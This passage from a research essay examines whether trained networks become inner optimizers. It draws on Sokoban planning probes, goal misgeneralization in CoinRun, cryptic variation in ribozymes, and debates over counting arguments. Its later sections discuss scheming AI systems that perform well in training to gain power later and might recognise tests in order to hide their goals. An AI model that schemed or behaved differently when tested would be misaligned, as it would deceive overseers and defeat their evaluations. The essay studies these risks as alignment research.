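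The network can do well in two ways. It can work out which table a sequence came from and recall that table, or it can count what has followed the current symbol earlier in the sequence. Recalling a table gives good predictions after fewer symbols, but the weights have to store all *K* tables. Only counting works on a sequence from a new table. Which method the network used depended on *K*:

| Number of tables | Result of training |
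|---|---|
| Below a first threshold | The network memorizes the tables |
| Between the two thresholds | The network learns to count, then switches to memorizing |
| Above a second threshold | The network learns to count and continues to do so |

The first threshold depends on which mechanism develops faster. Above it, counting appears after about the same amount of training regardless of the number of tables. The second threshold seems to depend on how many tables the network can store and retrieve. Just below this threshold, the network counts for a long time before it switches. Halving the distance to the threshold makes this period about four times as long.

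Gibson and colleagues identified the mechanisms by replacing the signal on one internal connection at a time with its average and measuring how much the predictions changed. The network counts in two steps. The first attention layer attaches to each symbol a record of the one before it. The second layer then finds where this record matches the current symbol and reads off which symbols appeared there. To memorize, the network combines evidence from the whole sequence into a summary of which table is in use, and later layers turn this summary into a prediction.

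This supports one step in Hubinger and colleagues' argument, that varied tasks can make training replace stored answers with a general method. But the general method here, counting what came next, isn't a search, because it involves no options and no objective. Varied tasks would lead to a search only if searching were the general method that training found most easily.

The experiment also shows that the order in which mechanisms develop can affect which one a network ends up with. Between the two thresholds, the network learns to count first, even though memorizing eventually gives a lower training loss. If training had stopped early, the network would still have been counting.

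### Planning in Sokoban

In Sokoban, the player must push four boxes onto four targets on a grid. The player cannot pull boxes, so one wrong push can make the puzzle impossible. *Interpreting Emergent Planning in Model-Free Reinforcement Learning* (Bush, Chung and colleagues, 2025) studies a recurrent network that learned the game by reinforcement learning over 250 million moves. Its designers gave it no model of the game and no search procedure. After training, it solved 97.3% of new puzzles.

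The network's internal activity forms a grid that lines up with the board. The network passes this activity through the same three layers three times for each move. It solves more of the difficult puzzles if the researchers first make it stand still for five moves, which gives it 15 extra passes. This suggests planning, but a complicated set of rules of thumb might also benefit from extra computation.

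To find out, Bush and colleagues trained linear probes, which are simple classifiers that predict a particular piece of information from a network's activity. For each square, a probe predicted whether the player would later push a box off it, and in which direction. Probes given the middle layer's activity at a square and its eight neighbours scored between 0.93 and 0.94 out of 1 for the four directions. Probes given the contents of the same nine board squares instead scored between 0.40 and 0.42. The network's activity therefore contained information about future pushes that was not obvious from the nearby squares.

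When drawn on the board, the predictions usually formed connected routes from boxes to targets. Routes grew forward from the boxes and backward from the targets, often several at once. In some puzzles, the network first formed a short route that was blocked, then replaced it with a longer one. Its plans became more accurate while it stood still.

The researchers then changed the plans to see whether the behaviour followed. They built 200 puzzles in which the player could take a short or a long route, and another 200 in which a box could. The network normally chose the short one. Using the directions in the activity that the probes had learned, they marked squares on the short route as ones it would never use, and marked the first step of the long route as planned. An attempt succeeded if the network then solved the puzzle by the long route:

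| Route | Success rate in the three layers | Success rate with random signals |
|---|---|---|
| The player's | 90–99% | 28–34% |
| A box's | 56–81% | 4–32% |

The plans therefore affect what the network does. They appeared at the same stage of training as the ability to benefit from standing still. The evidence that the network compares plans was less direct, because it came mainly from individual puzzles in which a plan changed.

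### How the Sokoban network builds a route

*Path Channels and Plan Extension Kernels* (Taufeeque, Tucker and colleagues, 2025), a follow-up study, examined the weights of a separately trained network of the same design. The network's activity consists of 96 grids, called channels. The study found that 59 of these represent planned routes. One channel, for example, is active at squares from which a box will move down.

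Erasing what these 59 channels had stored from earlier steps lowered the share of puzzles solved by 57.6%, while doing the same to the other 37 channels lowered it by 10.5%. Erasing a random 37 of the 59 lowered it by 41.3%, so the number of channels does not fully explain the difference.

The network builds its routes as follows:

1. Some filters (small sets of weights that the network applies at every square) detect the boxes and targets, and mark the first few squares of possible routes next to them.
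2. Other filters extend these routes, forward from the boxes and backward from the targets. They extend straight lines more strongly than turns, so the network prefers to turn only when it can't continue.
3. Walls and other obstacles produce negative activity, which spreads back along a route and erases the part that led to the obstacle. Another route can then take its place.
4. If routes lead in different directions from the same square, the more active one suppresses the others.

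Taufeeque and colleagues tested parts of this account. When they removed the connections responsible for the last step, two equally good routes both stayed active. When they made the filters that extend routes 1.4 times as strong, a network trained only on 10-by-10 boards solved a 40-by-40 board. They found the same kinds of filters in four other networks trained from different random starting weights.

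The filters also place activity on the square that a move would lead to, so they contain part of a model of the game, which nobody had programmed into the network.

Taufeeque and colleagues conclude that agentic mesa-optimizers exist and that this network is one. The network clearly has options, which are the possible routes, and it compares them by erasing routes that fail and letting the more active of the rest win. Whether it represents an objective is harder to judge. The targets are the source of the positive activity that routes need, so the network represents what a route should reach. But it does not calculate a score for each complete route. Training deducts 0.1 points for every move, yet the activity along a route does not reflect its length. Short routes usually win because they connect a box to a target sooner.

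The path-finder from the maze example also finds the shortest route without comparing the lengths of complete routes. Anyone who accepts the path-finder as an optimizer therefore has good reason to accept the Sokoban network as one too. A stricter reading that requires an explicit score for each option would exclude both.

### Chess moves and rhymes

In 2024, Erik Jenner and colleagues reported look-ahead in the neural network of the chess program Leela Chess Zero. The full program combines this network with a programmed search, but they studied the network alone, which chooses a move in a single pass. In positions with one clearly best line of play, a probe predicted the best move two turns ahead with 92% accuracy. Disrupting the network's activity at the squares involved in future moves also made its choice of move worse.

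Bush and colleagues point out that this work did not investigate a wider ability to plan. A network can represent the later moves of one good line without comparing that line with others. Unlike the Sokoban network, Leela's network is trained partly to imitate the moves that the programmed search prefers, so training directly favors reproducing the results of a search.

In 2025, researchers at Anthropic found planning in the language model Claude 3.5 Haiku. When the model wrote the second line of a rhyming couplet, possible rhyming words became active inside it before the line began. In one poem, the researchers suppressed the word "rabbit", and the model wrote a line ending in "habit". This shows that the model had chosen an ending before writing the line and wrote toward it. The candidate words are options of a kind, but it is less clear how the model compares them. Taufeeque and colleagues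 note that such explanations cover only the prompt studied, whereas their own analysis of the weights applies to every input.

Many newer models write out long chains of reasoning before they answer. Bush and colleagues give the example of DeepSeek-R1, a language model trained mainly by reinforcement learning, which sometimes corrects mistakes in its reasoning. When a model writes down one approach, finds a problem and tries another, the text contains both the options and the comparison. It may also contain the objective, since users often state it in their questions.

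This is the less demanding kind of loop described earlier. It does not show that the model also searches within a single pass, or that it has a lasting objective of its own. In 2025, Taufeeque and colleagues considered it unresolved whether modern AI agents internally optimize for a goal. In their maze study, Arghal and colleagues found evidence of a plan inside a language model, but no evidence that the model chose between plans.

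### Does the architecture predict where search appears?

The networks differ in how they repeat a calculation, and in how much of a search researchers have found in them:

| Network | How it repeats a step | Options | Comparison | Objective |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Attention layers that fit a linear rule | One layer per step | Possible rules, but only implicitly | Implicit in the sum | Squared error, but only implicitly |
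| Transformer that counts symbols | No repeated step | None | None | None |
| Sokoban network | Same three layers, three times per move | Routes | Failed routes disappear and the more active one wins | Targets, without a score for each route |
| Leela's chess network | Separate layers | Future moves | Unclear | Unclear |
| Claude 3.5 Haiku | Separate layers, repeated for each new token | Rhyming words | Unclear | Unclear |

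The clearest example of search is in the network that reuses its layers, as one would expect if loops are harder to implement without shared weights. But researchers chose this network because it already behaved as if it planned, and Sokoban is a game that rewards planning. We can't separate the effects of the architecture and the task from the table alone.

Bush and colleagues made a more direct comparison by training two other networks on Sokoban, each for 100 million moves. Both perform nine layers of calculation per move, but one uses a single layer nine times and the other uses nine different layers once each:

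| Network | New puzzles solved | Extra medium-difficulty puzzles solved after standing still |
|---|---|---|
| One layer, used nine times | 84.9% | 0.8% |
| Nine layers, used once each | 94.2% | 5.3% |

Probes found plans in both networks, and changing the plans changed the networks' behaviour. Reusing a layer within a move was therefore not necessary for forming plans. The network that reused a layer played worse, possibly because it had far fewer weights. Both networks also keep their internal activity from one move to the next, so even the one with nine layers can continue to work on a plan over several moves.

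A third network was a ResNet, an ordinary feedforward design with 24 blocks of layers and no recurrence. Probes could still predict future moves from its activity. Predictions of how the boxes would move improved up to about the tenth block, and predictions of the player's path improved up to about the sixteenth. Bush and colleagues suggest that the network first plans how to move the boxes and then works out where the player has to walk, but they regard this evidence as preliminary.

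So depth can probably replace recurrence when the board is small. Routes that need more steps than the network has layers would be harder to compute, unless the network finds a shortcut or can continue the computation on the next move.

Another form of weight sharing may matter more. All of these Sokoban networks apply the same filters at every square, so a layer that learns to extend a route in one corner can do so everywhere. None of the experiments removed this sharing. The experiments also all used tasks in which nearby squares affect each other, which makes it natural to build a route piece by piece. Bush and colleagues say it is still unknown whether a generic agent can learn to plan in a generic environment.

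### What competence alone can prove

Examining weights takes a lot of work, and Taufeeque and colleagues could do it in such detail partly because their network was small. Theorems are another way to learn about a system's internals. Richens, Abel and colleagues (2025) proved in *General agents contain world models* that any agent that is good at enough multi-step goals must contain a predictive model of its environment.

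*An Introduction to World Models for Generalist Agents* (2026) describes the term "world model" as ambiguous, since people use it for everything from video generators to learned simulators. Richens and colleagues use it to mean an estimate of the probability *P* that action *a* in state *s* leads to state *s*′, for every combination of *s*, *a* and *s*′.

Their proof works by offering the agent a choice. Suppose that pulling a lever opens a door 70% of the time. The agent has to pull it 100 times, and can aim for the door to open either at most *k* times or more than *k* times. Its first action shows which result it has chosen. A competent agent chooses "more than 50" if *k* is 50 and "at most 90" if *k* is 90. It switches when *k* is about 70, so an observer who tries many values of *k* can infer from these choices alone that the probability is about 0.7.

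The accuracy of the estimate depends on how competent the agent is:

$$\left|\hat{P}-P\right| \le \sqrt{\frac{2P(1-P)}{(n-1)(1-\delta)}}$$

The left side is the error of the estimate. The depth *n* is the length of the longest sequence of sub-goals the agent can handle, and δ is its failure rate relative to the best possible agent, so an agent with a δ of 0.1 succeeds at least 90% as often as the best one. Each pull of the lever counts as two sub-goals (pulling it and getting a particular result), and the first action counts as one, so the test above has a depth of 201. If δ is 0.1, the error is at most about 0.05. With 10,000 pulls, it would be at most about 0.005.

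The theorem assumes that the environment has a finite number of states and fixed probabilities, and that the agent can eventually get from any state to any other. The agent must see the whole state and always act the same way in the same circumstances. It must also meet the standard of competence on every goal up to the given depth, although the proof uses only a small subset of those goals.

The theorem also requires goals with more than one step. Richens and colleagues proved that an agent that aims only for the best immediate result can choose perfectly without revealing anything about the probabilities. Suppose one lever opens a door 90% of the time and another 80% of the time. The agent only has to know that the first is better, and it would make the same choice if the figures were 20% and 10%.

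Real agents rarely meet such a strict standard, so Richens and colleagues also tested agents in a random environment with 20 states and five actions. These agents violated the theorem's assumptions by failing completely at some goals. The method still recovered the probabilities with a small average error, which shrank roughly in proportion to 1/√*n*, as the theorem predicts for agents that meet its assumptions.

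Cifuentes (2026), in *General Agents Contain World Models, even under Partial Observability and Stochasticity*, removed two of the assumptions by extending the theorem to agents that choose partly at random and agents that see only part of the state. For agents that choose partly at random, the failure rate δ must be below one half. Otherwise, an agent could choose between the two results by tossing a coin, which would succeed at least half as often as the best choice but reveal nothing about the probability. Cifuentes also showed that the agent needs to be good only at goals with two alternatives, which greatly reduces the number of goals it must handle.

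### Why a world model is not yet an inner optimizer

Richens and colleagues state that their theorem proves that the agent's policy encodes a world model, not that the agent uses it to plan. Suppose someone calculated the best action for every situation and every goal up to some depth, and stored the results in a lookup table. The table would meet the conditions of the theorem, and an observer could recover the probabilities by querying it about levers and doors. But like the table of maze routes, it would not search, and the observer would have to extract the model.

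Such a table would be enormous. Cifuentes notes that the number of possible goals grows doubly exponentially with their depth, so a real agent that met the conditions would need a more compact method. The compression argument then applies again, with the same weakness, because planning with a model is only one of the compact methods that might work. The theorem does show that whatever method the agent uses must somehow contain information about how its environment works.

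The theorem also does not settle whether today's language models have world models. The survey *Agentic Large Language Models* (2026) describes this question as contested. The AI researcher Yann LeCun has argued that models which generate text one token at a time cannot have world models, while other researchers have reported evidence on both sides. The theorem applies only to an agent that is competent enough at goals in a particular environment, and the real world is not a finite set of states with fixed probabilities.

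A system can also have access to a world model but lack a reliable procedure for using it to choose between actions. *Current Agents Fail to Leverage World Model as Tool for Foresight* (2026) tested language-model agents that had access to a separate simulator, which could show them what might happen next. The agents often did not use it, especially when answering questions about images. In tasks that required a series of actions, the simulations sometimes improved their plans. But the agents also misread the results, or kept making new plans without getting closer to the goal.

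## What settles the goal of an inner optimizer?

If training produces a network that searches, the network's inner objective determines what it searches for. Training affects that objective only through the network's outputs, so two objectives that lead to the same outputs on every training example get the same score. Similarly, variants in an evolving population can be equally fit in one environment but differ in another. Biologists call these hidden differences cryptic variation. In fruit flies, for example, the protein Hsp90 normally masks the effects of some mutations. *Synthetic Approaches as Empirical Tools for Testing Evolutionary Theory* describes Rutherford and Lindquist's finding that these effects appear under stress as various changes in the flies' bodies.

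### Hidden differences in a ribozyme

Hayden, Ferrada and Wagner (2011), in *Cryptic genetic variation promotes rapid evolutionary adaptation in an RNA enzyme*, tested whether cryptic variation can speed up evolution. They used a ribozyme, an RNA molecule that speeds up a chemical reaction, in this case the cutting of other RNA. For ten generations, they introduced an average of one mutation per molecule in two populations and kept only the molecules that could still cut their usual target. They made conditions harsher for one population by adding a chemical that destabilizes RNA. By the end, more than 99% of the molecules they sampled had at least one mutation, yet neither population had become measurably better or worse at cutting.

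The researchers then changed one chemical group in the target, at the point where the ribozyme cuts it, which made it harder to cut. They evolved both populations on the new target for eight generations, alongside a third population of the original ribozyme. The populations with cryptic variation adapted much faster:

| Starting population | Average improvement per generation, up to generation 5 |
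|---|---|
| Cryptic variation, normal conditions | 19.5% |
| Cryptic variation, harsher conditions | 15.5% |
| Original ribozyme | 2.5% |

The differences are about eightfold and sixfold. Much of the improvement in the second population came from a variant with four mutations. This variant cut the new target more than twice as fast as the original ribozyme did. None of the four mutations had given a significant advantage on the old target. After the ten generations of neutral change, no sampled molecule had all four, but some already had two or three. By the end of the experiment, 23% of the second population had all four, compared with 0.2% of the population that had started from the original ribozyme.

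Selection on the old target could not have favoured these mutations for their effect on the new one, and Hayden and colleagues describe the match as fortuitous. A population benefits from such luck because it carries many variants at once and selection continues in the new environment. Training usually produces one network, and its developers may stop training it before it encounters anything new. If that network has the wrong variant, there is no better one to replace it. Cryptic variation could therefore make networks less reliable, even if it makes populations more adaptable.

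### Red doors

Hubinger and colleagues give an example of two inner objectives that training cannot distinguish. A network learns to navigate mazes and is rewarded for reaching a door. All the doors in training are red, and reaching something red always means reaching a door, so a network that looks for doors and one that looks for red things earn the same reward.

Suppose the network then enters a maze with blue doors and red objects that are not doors. It might go to a door, or it might go just as skilfully to a red object. Hubinger and colleagues call an inner optimizer pseudo-aligned if its objective agrees with the outer search's objective on the training data but not in all other situations. In biological terms, "reach a door" and "reach something red" are neutral variants in the training mazes, but they can lead to different behaviour in the maze with blue doors.

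*The Impossibility of Eliciting Latent Knowledge* (2026) shows more generally that if the training environment is ambiguous between two sufficiently different goals, training may produce an agent that pursues the wrong one in other environments. The result doesn't establish how often this happens. To find out, researchers have to train networks on ambiguous data and see what they do.

### Nearly equal scores, different rules

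In *BERTs of a feather do not generalize together*, McCoy, Min and Linzen (2019) fine-tuned the language model BERT (trained it further for a particular task) 100 times. The task was to judge whether one sentence follows from another. The runs used the same data and differed only in the order of the examples and in the starting weights of the small final part that gives the answer.

On a standard test, all 100 models scored between 83.6% and 84.8%. The researchers then tested them on sentences designed to catch models that rely on shortcuts, such as assuming that one sentence follows from another if it uses the same words. A model using this shortcut will wrongly conclude from "the doctor visited the lawyer" that the lawyer visited the doctor. On sentences with the subject and object swapped in this way, accuracy ranged from 0% to 66%.

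The models were fairly consistent on five of the six main groups of test sentences but differed widely on the sixth, where shared words are misleading. A new test therefore reveals cryptic variation only if it separates the rules the models might have learned. According to *Understanding the Inner Workings of Language Models Through Representation Dissimilarity* (2023), Juneja and co-workers later found that the models that used grammar and those that relied on shared words occupied separate low-loss regions of weight space. They were like RNA molecules that have the same structure but lie on different neutral networks, so drift would not easily turn one kind into the other.

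Larger models can also vary in this way. Ginjala, Fosler-Lussier and Parthasarathy (2026), in *Fairness Beyond a Single Run*, fine-tuned a speech-recognition model with 2 billion parameters. Six of their runs started from identical weights and differed only in the random seed, a number that sets things such as the order of the training examples. On new recordings from the same source as the training data, the models' error rates differed by at most 0.04 percentage points. On a different collection of recordings, they differed by up to 8.57 points, and the model that had done best on the familiar source did worst. A version with 8 billion parameters showed the same pattern over three runs, with differences of 0.06 and 2.66 points.

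The seed also affected how much worse the models did for some groups of speakers than for others. This effect grew when the training data increased from 100 to 460 hours of similar recordings. It generally shrank when the data increased to 960 hours and included more varied recordings. Variety may therefore matter more than quantity, though a direct comparison of the two was inconclusive. We would expect variety to matter more if varied data distinguish between rules that previously scored the same.

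Other training runs have been more alike. *PolyPythias* (2025) compares 50 language models trained from scratch, with ten seeds at each of five sizes from 14 million to 410 million parameters. Apart from a few outliers, training was very consistent. But the BERT models were also consistent by most measures, and similar averages can hide differences. *Assessing the Macro and Micro Effects of Random Seeds on Fine-Tuning* (2025) gives an example of two runs that both reach 60% accuracy but have only 20% of their predictions in common.

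These experiments show that chance can decide which rule a network follows when the rules score almost the same. Nothing in the experiments requires the network to have an inner objective. The result can be more predictable with agents that pursue a goal.

### The coin at the end of the level

CoinRun is a video game in which the player starts at the left of a level, avoids enemies and obstacles, and collects a coin. Langosco, Koch and colleagues (2021), in *Goal Misgeneralization in Deep Reinforcement Learning*, trained agents on levels where the coin was always at the right-hand end. When they moved the coin to random places, the agents still avoided obstacles competently, but they generally ignored the coin and ran to the end. Langosco and colleagues call this goal misgeneralization, meaning that an agent keeps its skills in a new situation but pursues a goal other than the one its designers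 rewarded.

The agents sometimes touch the coin by accident, so the success rate alone can be misleading. In *CoinRun* (2023), an agent trained on the usual levels got the randomly placed coin 59.1% of the time, compared with 55.5% for a baseline agent. The trained agent could have done slightly better just because it was better at avoiding enemies.

In a setup close to the red-door maze, Langosco and colleagues also trained an agent to reach a yellow line, then gave it a choice between a yellow gem and a red line. It went to the gem 89% of the time, so it mostly followed colour rather than shape. In a third game, they rewarded an agent for opening chests, which each required a key. Keys were scarce in training, so collecting every key was a good policy. When they made keys plentiful, the agent still tended to collect them all before opening the remaining chests.

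Within each experiment, agents trained with different seeds behaved consistently, unlike the BERT models. "Get the coin" and "go right" were neutral variants in training, but which one the agents learned was not random. Langosco and colleagues expect agents to learn substitute goals that depend on simpler features than the intended goal or bring rewards more often.

A few levels that separate the two goals can change which one an agent learns. When the researchers placed the coin at random in just 2% of the training levels, the agents became much better at pursuing it, even though an agent that ignored the coin would lose only about 1% of the total reward if it still touched the coin in half of these levels. *Goal Misgeneralization* (2022) reports that when training coins could appear anywhere in the rightmost 20% of the level, the agent learned to collect coins anywhere.

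Small differences in reward do not always settle which goal an agent learns. In a maze with cheese always in the top right corner, the agent learned to go to the corner. Langosco and colleagues then trained agents with the cheese placed at random in a region around the corner. The agents still relied on the cheese's usual location unless the region was quite large. *Mitigating Goal Misgeneralization via Minimax Regret* (2025) studies training that concentrates on levels with high regret, which is the difference between the best possible reward and the reward the agent gets. An agent with a substitute goal has high regret on levels that distinguish that goal from the intended one, so it trains more on those levels.

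It is unclear whether the CoinRun agents have inner objectives in the strict sense. Langosco and colleagues inferred the agents' goals from behaviour. They found that the part of the network that chooses actions had learned a different substitute goal from the part that predicts future reward, so the network may have had no single objective. The Sokoban network, which builds and compares routes to its targets, is a better candidate for an inner optimizer, but in ordinary Sokoban there is little doubt that the routes should reach the targets.

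### Can one count the possible goals?

The red-door example has only two goals, but many others, such as "reach a red door unless it is Tuesday", would lead to the same behaviour in training. Only a few of them are what the designers intended. According to the counting argument, training is therefore likely to produce an unintended one.

*Scheming AIs* (Carlsmith, 2023) applies this argument to schemers, which are AI systems that do well in training as part of a plan to gain power later. Carlsmith imagines a system rewarded for collecting gold coins. A system that isn't scheming needs a goal closely tied to gold coins to earn a high reward. A schemer could want to maximize paperclips or staples over all time, because either goal would give it a reason to do well in training. Far more goals are therefore compatible with scheming.

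Carlsmith does not think this alone shows that training will produce a schemer. If a town has ten Chinese restaurants for every Mexican one, it doesn't follow that Bob will eat Chinese food, because he may prefer Mexican. Carlsmith relies more on what he calls the hazy counting argument. There seem to be many ways for a system to become a schemer and still earn a high reward, so the possibility deserves serious weight unless there is a reason training would avoid it.

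The same flexibility creates a problem for schemers, a point Carlsmith credits to Katja Grace. If all these goals lead to the same behaviour in training, a schemer's goal could drift from paperclips to staples without losing reward. A schemer schemes partly to protect its present goal, and it has less reason to do so if that goal is likely to change anyway.

In *Counting arguments provide no evidence for AI doom*, Belrose and Pope (2024) object that the same kind of argument would show that neural networks never generalize. They consider a network that learned to add four-digit numbers from 992 examples. There are 100 million possible pairs of numbers and 19,999 possible sums, so about 10<sup>430,096,561</sup> functions give the right answer to every training example. Almost all of these functions are useless on other pairs, yet the trained network could add pairs it had not seen.

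Networks can represent the useless functions, but ordinary training avoids them. By rewarding failure on other examples, Tom Goldstein and co-workers trained networks that fit their training data almost perfectly but did no better than chance on a test. These networks were often close in weight space to ones that generalize.

Belrose and Pope conclude that counting arguments misuse the principle of indifference, which assigns equal probability to every possibility when there is no known reason to favour any of them. *Counting Arguments in AI Safety* (2026) uses Bertrand's paradox to illustrate the difficulty. Someone draws a random straight line across a circle, from edge to edge, and we want to know how likely it is to be longer than the side of an equilateral triangle that just fits inside the circle. The probability is 1/3 if they join two random points on the edge, 1/2 if they choose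 a random point along a radius and draw the line through it at a right angle to the radius, and 1/4 if they choose the line's midpoint at random from the whole disc. The question has no answer until we know how they choose the line. Likewise, the number of possible goals is uninformative without some account of how training arrives at one.

### Counting weights

Several people who replied to Belrose and Pope agreed that counting functions was a mistake, but thought the argument could still hold if it counted weight settings instead. Because random weights usually give simple functions, this version correctly predicts that networks generalize when the pattern in the data is simple. It also requires knowing how much of the weight space leads to each goal, which is much harder than listing goals.

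The amount of weight space that leads to a goal plays the same role as phenotype frequency does in RNA, so goals that earn the same reward need not be equally likely. If training resembled drawing random weights until some fit the training set *S*, the probability of ending up with goal *g* would be

$$P(g \mid S) = \frac{V(g)}{\sum_{g'} V(g')}$$

Here *V*(*g*) is the share of weight settings that fit the training set and give the network goal *g*, and the sum is over all goals that fit. Suppose there is one intended goal and 1,000 unintended ones:

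| How common the unintended goals are | Chance of the intended goal |
|---|---|
| Each is as common as the intended goal | 0.1% |
| Each is a million times rarer | 99.9% |
| One is 45 times more common than the intended goal, and the rest are a million times rarer | 2% |

The simple counting argument assumes the first row. The successful addition networks are more like the second, because training usually found the function people wanted. CoinRun is more like the third, because a single unintended goal, "go right", was enough.

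Small differences in the information a goal requires could greatly change these frequencies. Carlsmith supposes that a network already has 2<sup>50</sup> concepts, any of which could become its goal. Specifying a goal would then take about 50 bits, which Carlsmith considers negligible in a network with a trillion parameters. A bias toward saving parameters would therefore favour simple goals only slightly. But if each extra bit halves the share of random weights that work, a goal that needs 50 more bits is about 10<sup>15</sup> times rarer. So whether simplicity matters depends on whether we measure the space a goal takes up in the network or how often random weights produce it.

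The frequency of each goal is not enough to settle the question, because there may be many more complex goals than simple ones. One commenter on Belrose and Pope's essay argued that under any reasonable weighting, most of the probability falls on goals that people would not want. Another replied that this argument would seem to rule out much of what networks already do well, such as following instructions in languages that were missing from their instruction training. In the discussion of *Counting Arguments in AI Safety*, its author said that most possible genomes for an animal at least as intelligent as a mouse might produce a creature without legs, but that it is not hard for a selection process to favour legs.

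Scheming makes the dispute harder to settle with evidence like CoinRun's. Extra training levels helped the CoinRun agents because "go right" earned less reward on those levels. A schemer would recognize what the trainers wanted and do it, whatever its own goal. As another commenter pointed out, the CoinRun agents could not do this, so their improvement is weak evidence about systems that can.

### Does an inner goal have to be exact?

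Belrose and Pope also question whether there is an exact goal to count. They discuss the philosopher Jerry Fodor's argument about a frog that snaps at flies. In the frog's surroundings, small black dots are usually flies, so a frog that aims at flies and one that aims at black dots catch the same number of flies. Fodor thought natural selection could not determine which of the two a frog aims at, and he saw this as a problem for the theory. Belrose and Pope instead think a goal is a way of summarizing behaviour, so selection only has to produce frogs that catch flies in the situations they are likely to meet.

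This removes the philosophical puzzle but not the practical one. If most black dots stop being flies, the frog goes hungry, whether or not it ever had an exact goal. The CoinRun agents likewise missed coins. Predicting such failures requires knowing which features of the situation control the behaviour.

Belrose and Pope argue that two networks with the same inner objective could behave differently because they consider different options or make different errors in evaluating them. Suppose a hospital's planning system uses a language model to generate treatment plans, then picks the one that a classifier trained on past cases rates least likely to lead to a lawsuit. The system has an explicit objective, but its behavior also depends on which plans the language model proposes. If it considers a huge number of plans, it may choose one that exploits a flaw in the classifier, such as telling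 staff to keep cleaning the operating room and never operate. A measurement of which goals are common would also have to include which options networks consider and how they evaluate them.

### Finding out which goals are common

The most direct test is to train many networks on data that fit several goals equally well, then see what each one does when the goals conflict. The share of networks that pursue the intended goal estimates how often that training method produces it. Detecting rare outcomes takes many runs. If 3% of networks end up with an unintended goal, 100 runs would miss it about 5% of the time.

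*Understanding Goal Generalisation in Sequential Reinforcement Learning* (2026) works on a similar scale. It tests agents from more than 100 training pipelines, each in over 250 unfamiliar environments, to learn whether an agent's training predicts its behaviour. Comparing pipelines shows how data and training stages affect the goal, while repeating one pipeline with new seeds shows how much the goal depends on chance.

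Researchers could also compare the results with estimates of weight-space volume, using small networks and goals such as "reach the door" and "reach something red". If training produces the goal with the larger volume about as often as the formula predicts, the parameter–function map explains most of the outcome. If training produces "reach something red" more often than its volume suggests, gradient descent may find that goal first. An agent that already earns almost the full reward by following colour gets little further training signal to attend to shape, much as a common RNA structure can take over before a rarer one appears.

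Researchers could adapt the work on Sokoban to test a network's inner objective as well as its behaviour. They could train the network with targets that always have the same colour and shape, then separate colour from shape and use probes to see where its planned routes lead. They could repeat this with many seeds and larger networks. If routes led to the intended targets more often as networks grew and training became more varied, that would be evidence that intended goals are becoming more common. The probes would matter more than the behaviour for a system capable of scheming, since it might recognize the test and act as intended.

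## How alike are evolution and gradient descent as searches?

Biologists have a formula for how a population's traits respond to selection, and a very similar formula describes how a network's outputs respond to training. The biological one is Lande's equation, which Watanabe (2023), in *Exact expressions and numerical evaluation of average evolvability measures*, places at the core of the theory of how several traits evolve together:

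$$\Delta \bar{z} = G\beta$$

Here Δz̄ is the change in each trait's average over one generation. The selection gradient, β, measures how steeply fitness rises with each trait, and *Rapid evolution of quantitative traits* defines it as the derivative of the logarithm of mean fitness. *G* is a table of heritable variation. Its diagonal entries show how much each trait varies for genetic reasons, and its other entries show how much traits vary together.

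For a small step of gradient descent, the change in a network's outputs *f* is

$$\Delta f = -\eta K \frac{\partial L}{\partial f}, \qquad K_{ij} = \sum_w \frac{\partial f_i}{\partial w}\,\frac{\partial f_j}{\partial w}$$

where η is the learning rate and *L* is the loss. The table *K*, called the kernel, adds up over all the weights *w* how strongly each pair of outputs depends on the same weights. The minus sign appears because training lowers the loss while selection raises fitness. In both formulas, the outer search pushes in some direction, and a table of the changes the system can readily make determines where it goes.

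### Longer legs, heavier bodies

Suppose that selection favours longer legs in a mammal and is indifferent to body mass. Both traits have a genetic variance of 1, and because many genes affect overall size, their covariance is 0.6. With a selection gradient of 0.2 on leg length,

$$\begin{pmatrix}1 & 0.6\\ 0.6 & 1\end{pmatrix}\begin{pmatrix}0.2\\ 0\end{pmatrix}=\begin{pmatrix}0.2\\ 0.12\end{pmatrix}$$

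Body mass rises by 0.12 per generation although selection does not favour it. If selection also works against heavy bodies, with a gradient of −0.1, leg length rises by only 0.14, and body mass still rises by 0.02.

*Floral signals evolve in a predictable way under artificial and pollinator selection* splits such a response into a direct part, from selection on the trait itself, and an indirect part, from selection on the traits that vary with it. For leg length in the invented example, these are 0.2 and −0.06. *Impacts of genetic correlation on the independent evolution of body mass* measures how much a real link, between body mass and the length of the tibia (shin bone), limits the response to selection by setting the covariance to zero and recalculating. With zero covariance in the invented example, leg length would rise by the full 0.2 and body mass would fall by 0.1.

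A network with two weights can behave in the same way. If its first output is *w*<sub>1</sub> and its second is 0.6*w*<sub>1</sub> + 0.8*w*<sub>2</sub>, its kernel has the same four entries as the table above. With a learning rate of 1, a training step meant only to raise the first output by 0.2 also raises the second by 0.12, because both depend on *w*<sub>1</sub>.

If a population's genotypes vary only slightly around their mean, with variance σ² in every direction, and small genetic changes have small effects on the traits, then *G* is approximately σ²*K*, where *K* is the kernel of the genotype–phenotype map. The variance σ² plays the same role as the learning rate in gradient descent. A population of identical individuals has a *G* of zero and cannot respond to selection until mutation supplies some variation, whereas gradient descent can update a single network without any such variation.

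Both formulas are approximations. Houchmandzadeh (2013) points out in *An Alternative to the Breeder's and Lande's Equations* that the single-trait version of Lande's equation depends strongly on the parents' genotypes being normally distributed, and biologists cannot observe that distribution directly. The network formula holds only while the steps are small, and *K* changes as training continues.

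Similar formulas are also weak evidence that two processes will find similar solutions. *The Price equation reveals a universal force-metric-bias law of algorithmic learning* (2025) writes natural selection, Bayesian learning and several training methods in one form, as a force multiplied by a metric, plus a bias and some noise. Because this form fits so many processes, we can't use it to predict which of them would produce a planner.

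### When mutation becomes gradient descent

Some evolutionary algorithms are equivalent to gradient descent with added random noise. Whitelam, Selin and colleagues showed this in *Correspondence between neuroevolution and gradient descent* (2020) for networks trained by random mutation and selection, provided that the mutations are very small. The noise cancels out when averaged over many runs.

Kucharavy, Guerraoui and Dolamic (2023), in *Evolutionary Algorithms in the Light of SGD*, proved a related result for algorithms that try random changes to the weights, score each one separately and keep the best. As the number of changes tried per step goes to infinity, the chosen change approaches the SGD step for the same batch of examples. The proof assumes that the loss is smooth near the current weights and has a nonzero gradient there, and that the steps are very small. The algorithms come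 from a biological model with one copy of each gene, strong selection and mutations rare enough that each spreads or disappears independently of the others.

For an idealized living population, Grimmer, in *Evolutionary Meta-Learning in Neural Networks as a Neutral Testing Ground*, derives a similar rule. The organisms reproduce asexually, their genotypes are lists of continuous numbers, and mutations follow a normal distribution. The average genotype, φ, of a lineage then changes by

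$$\Delta\varphi = \sigma^2\, \nabla \log F(\varphi) + \text{noise}$$

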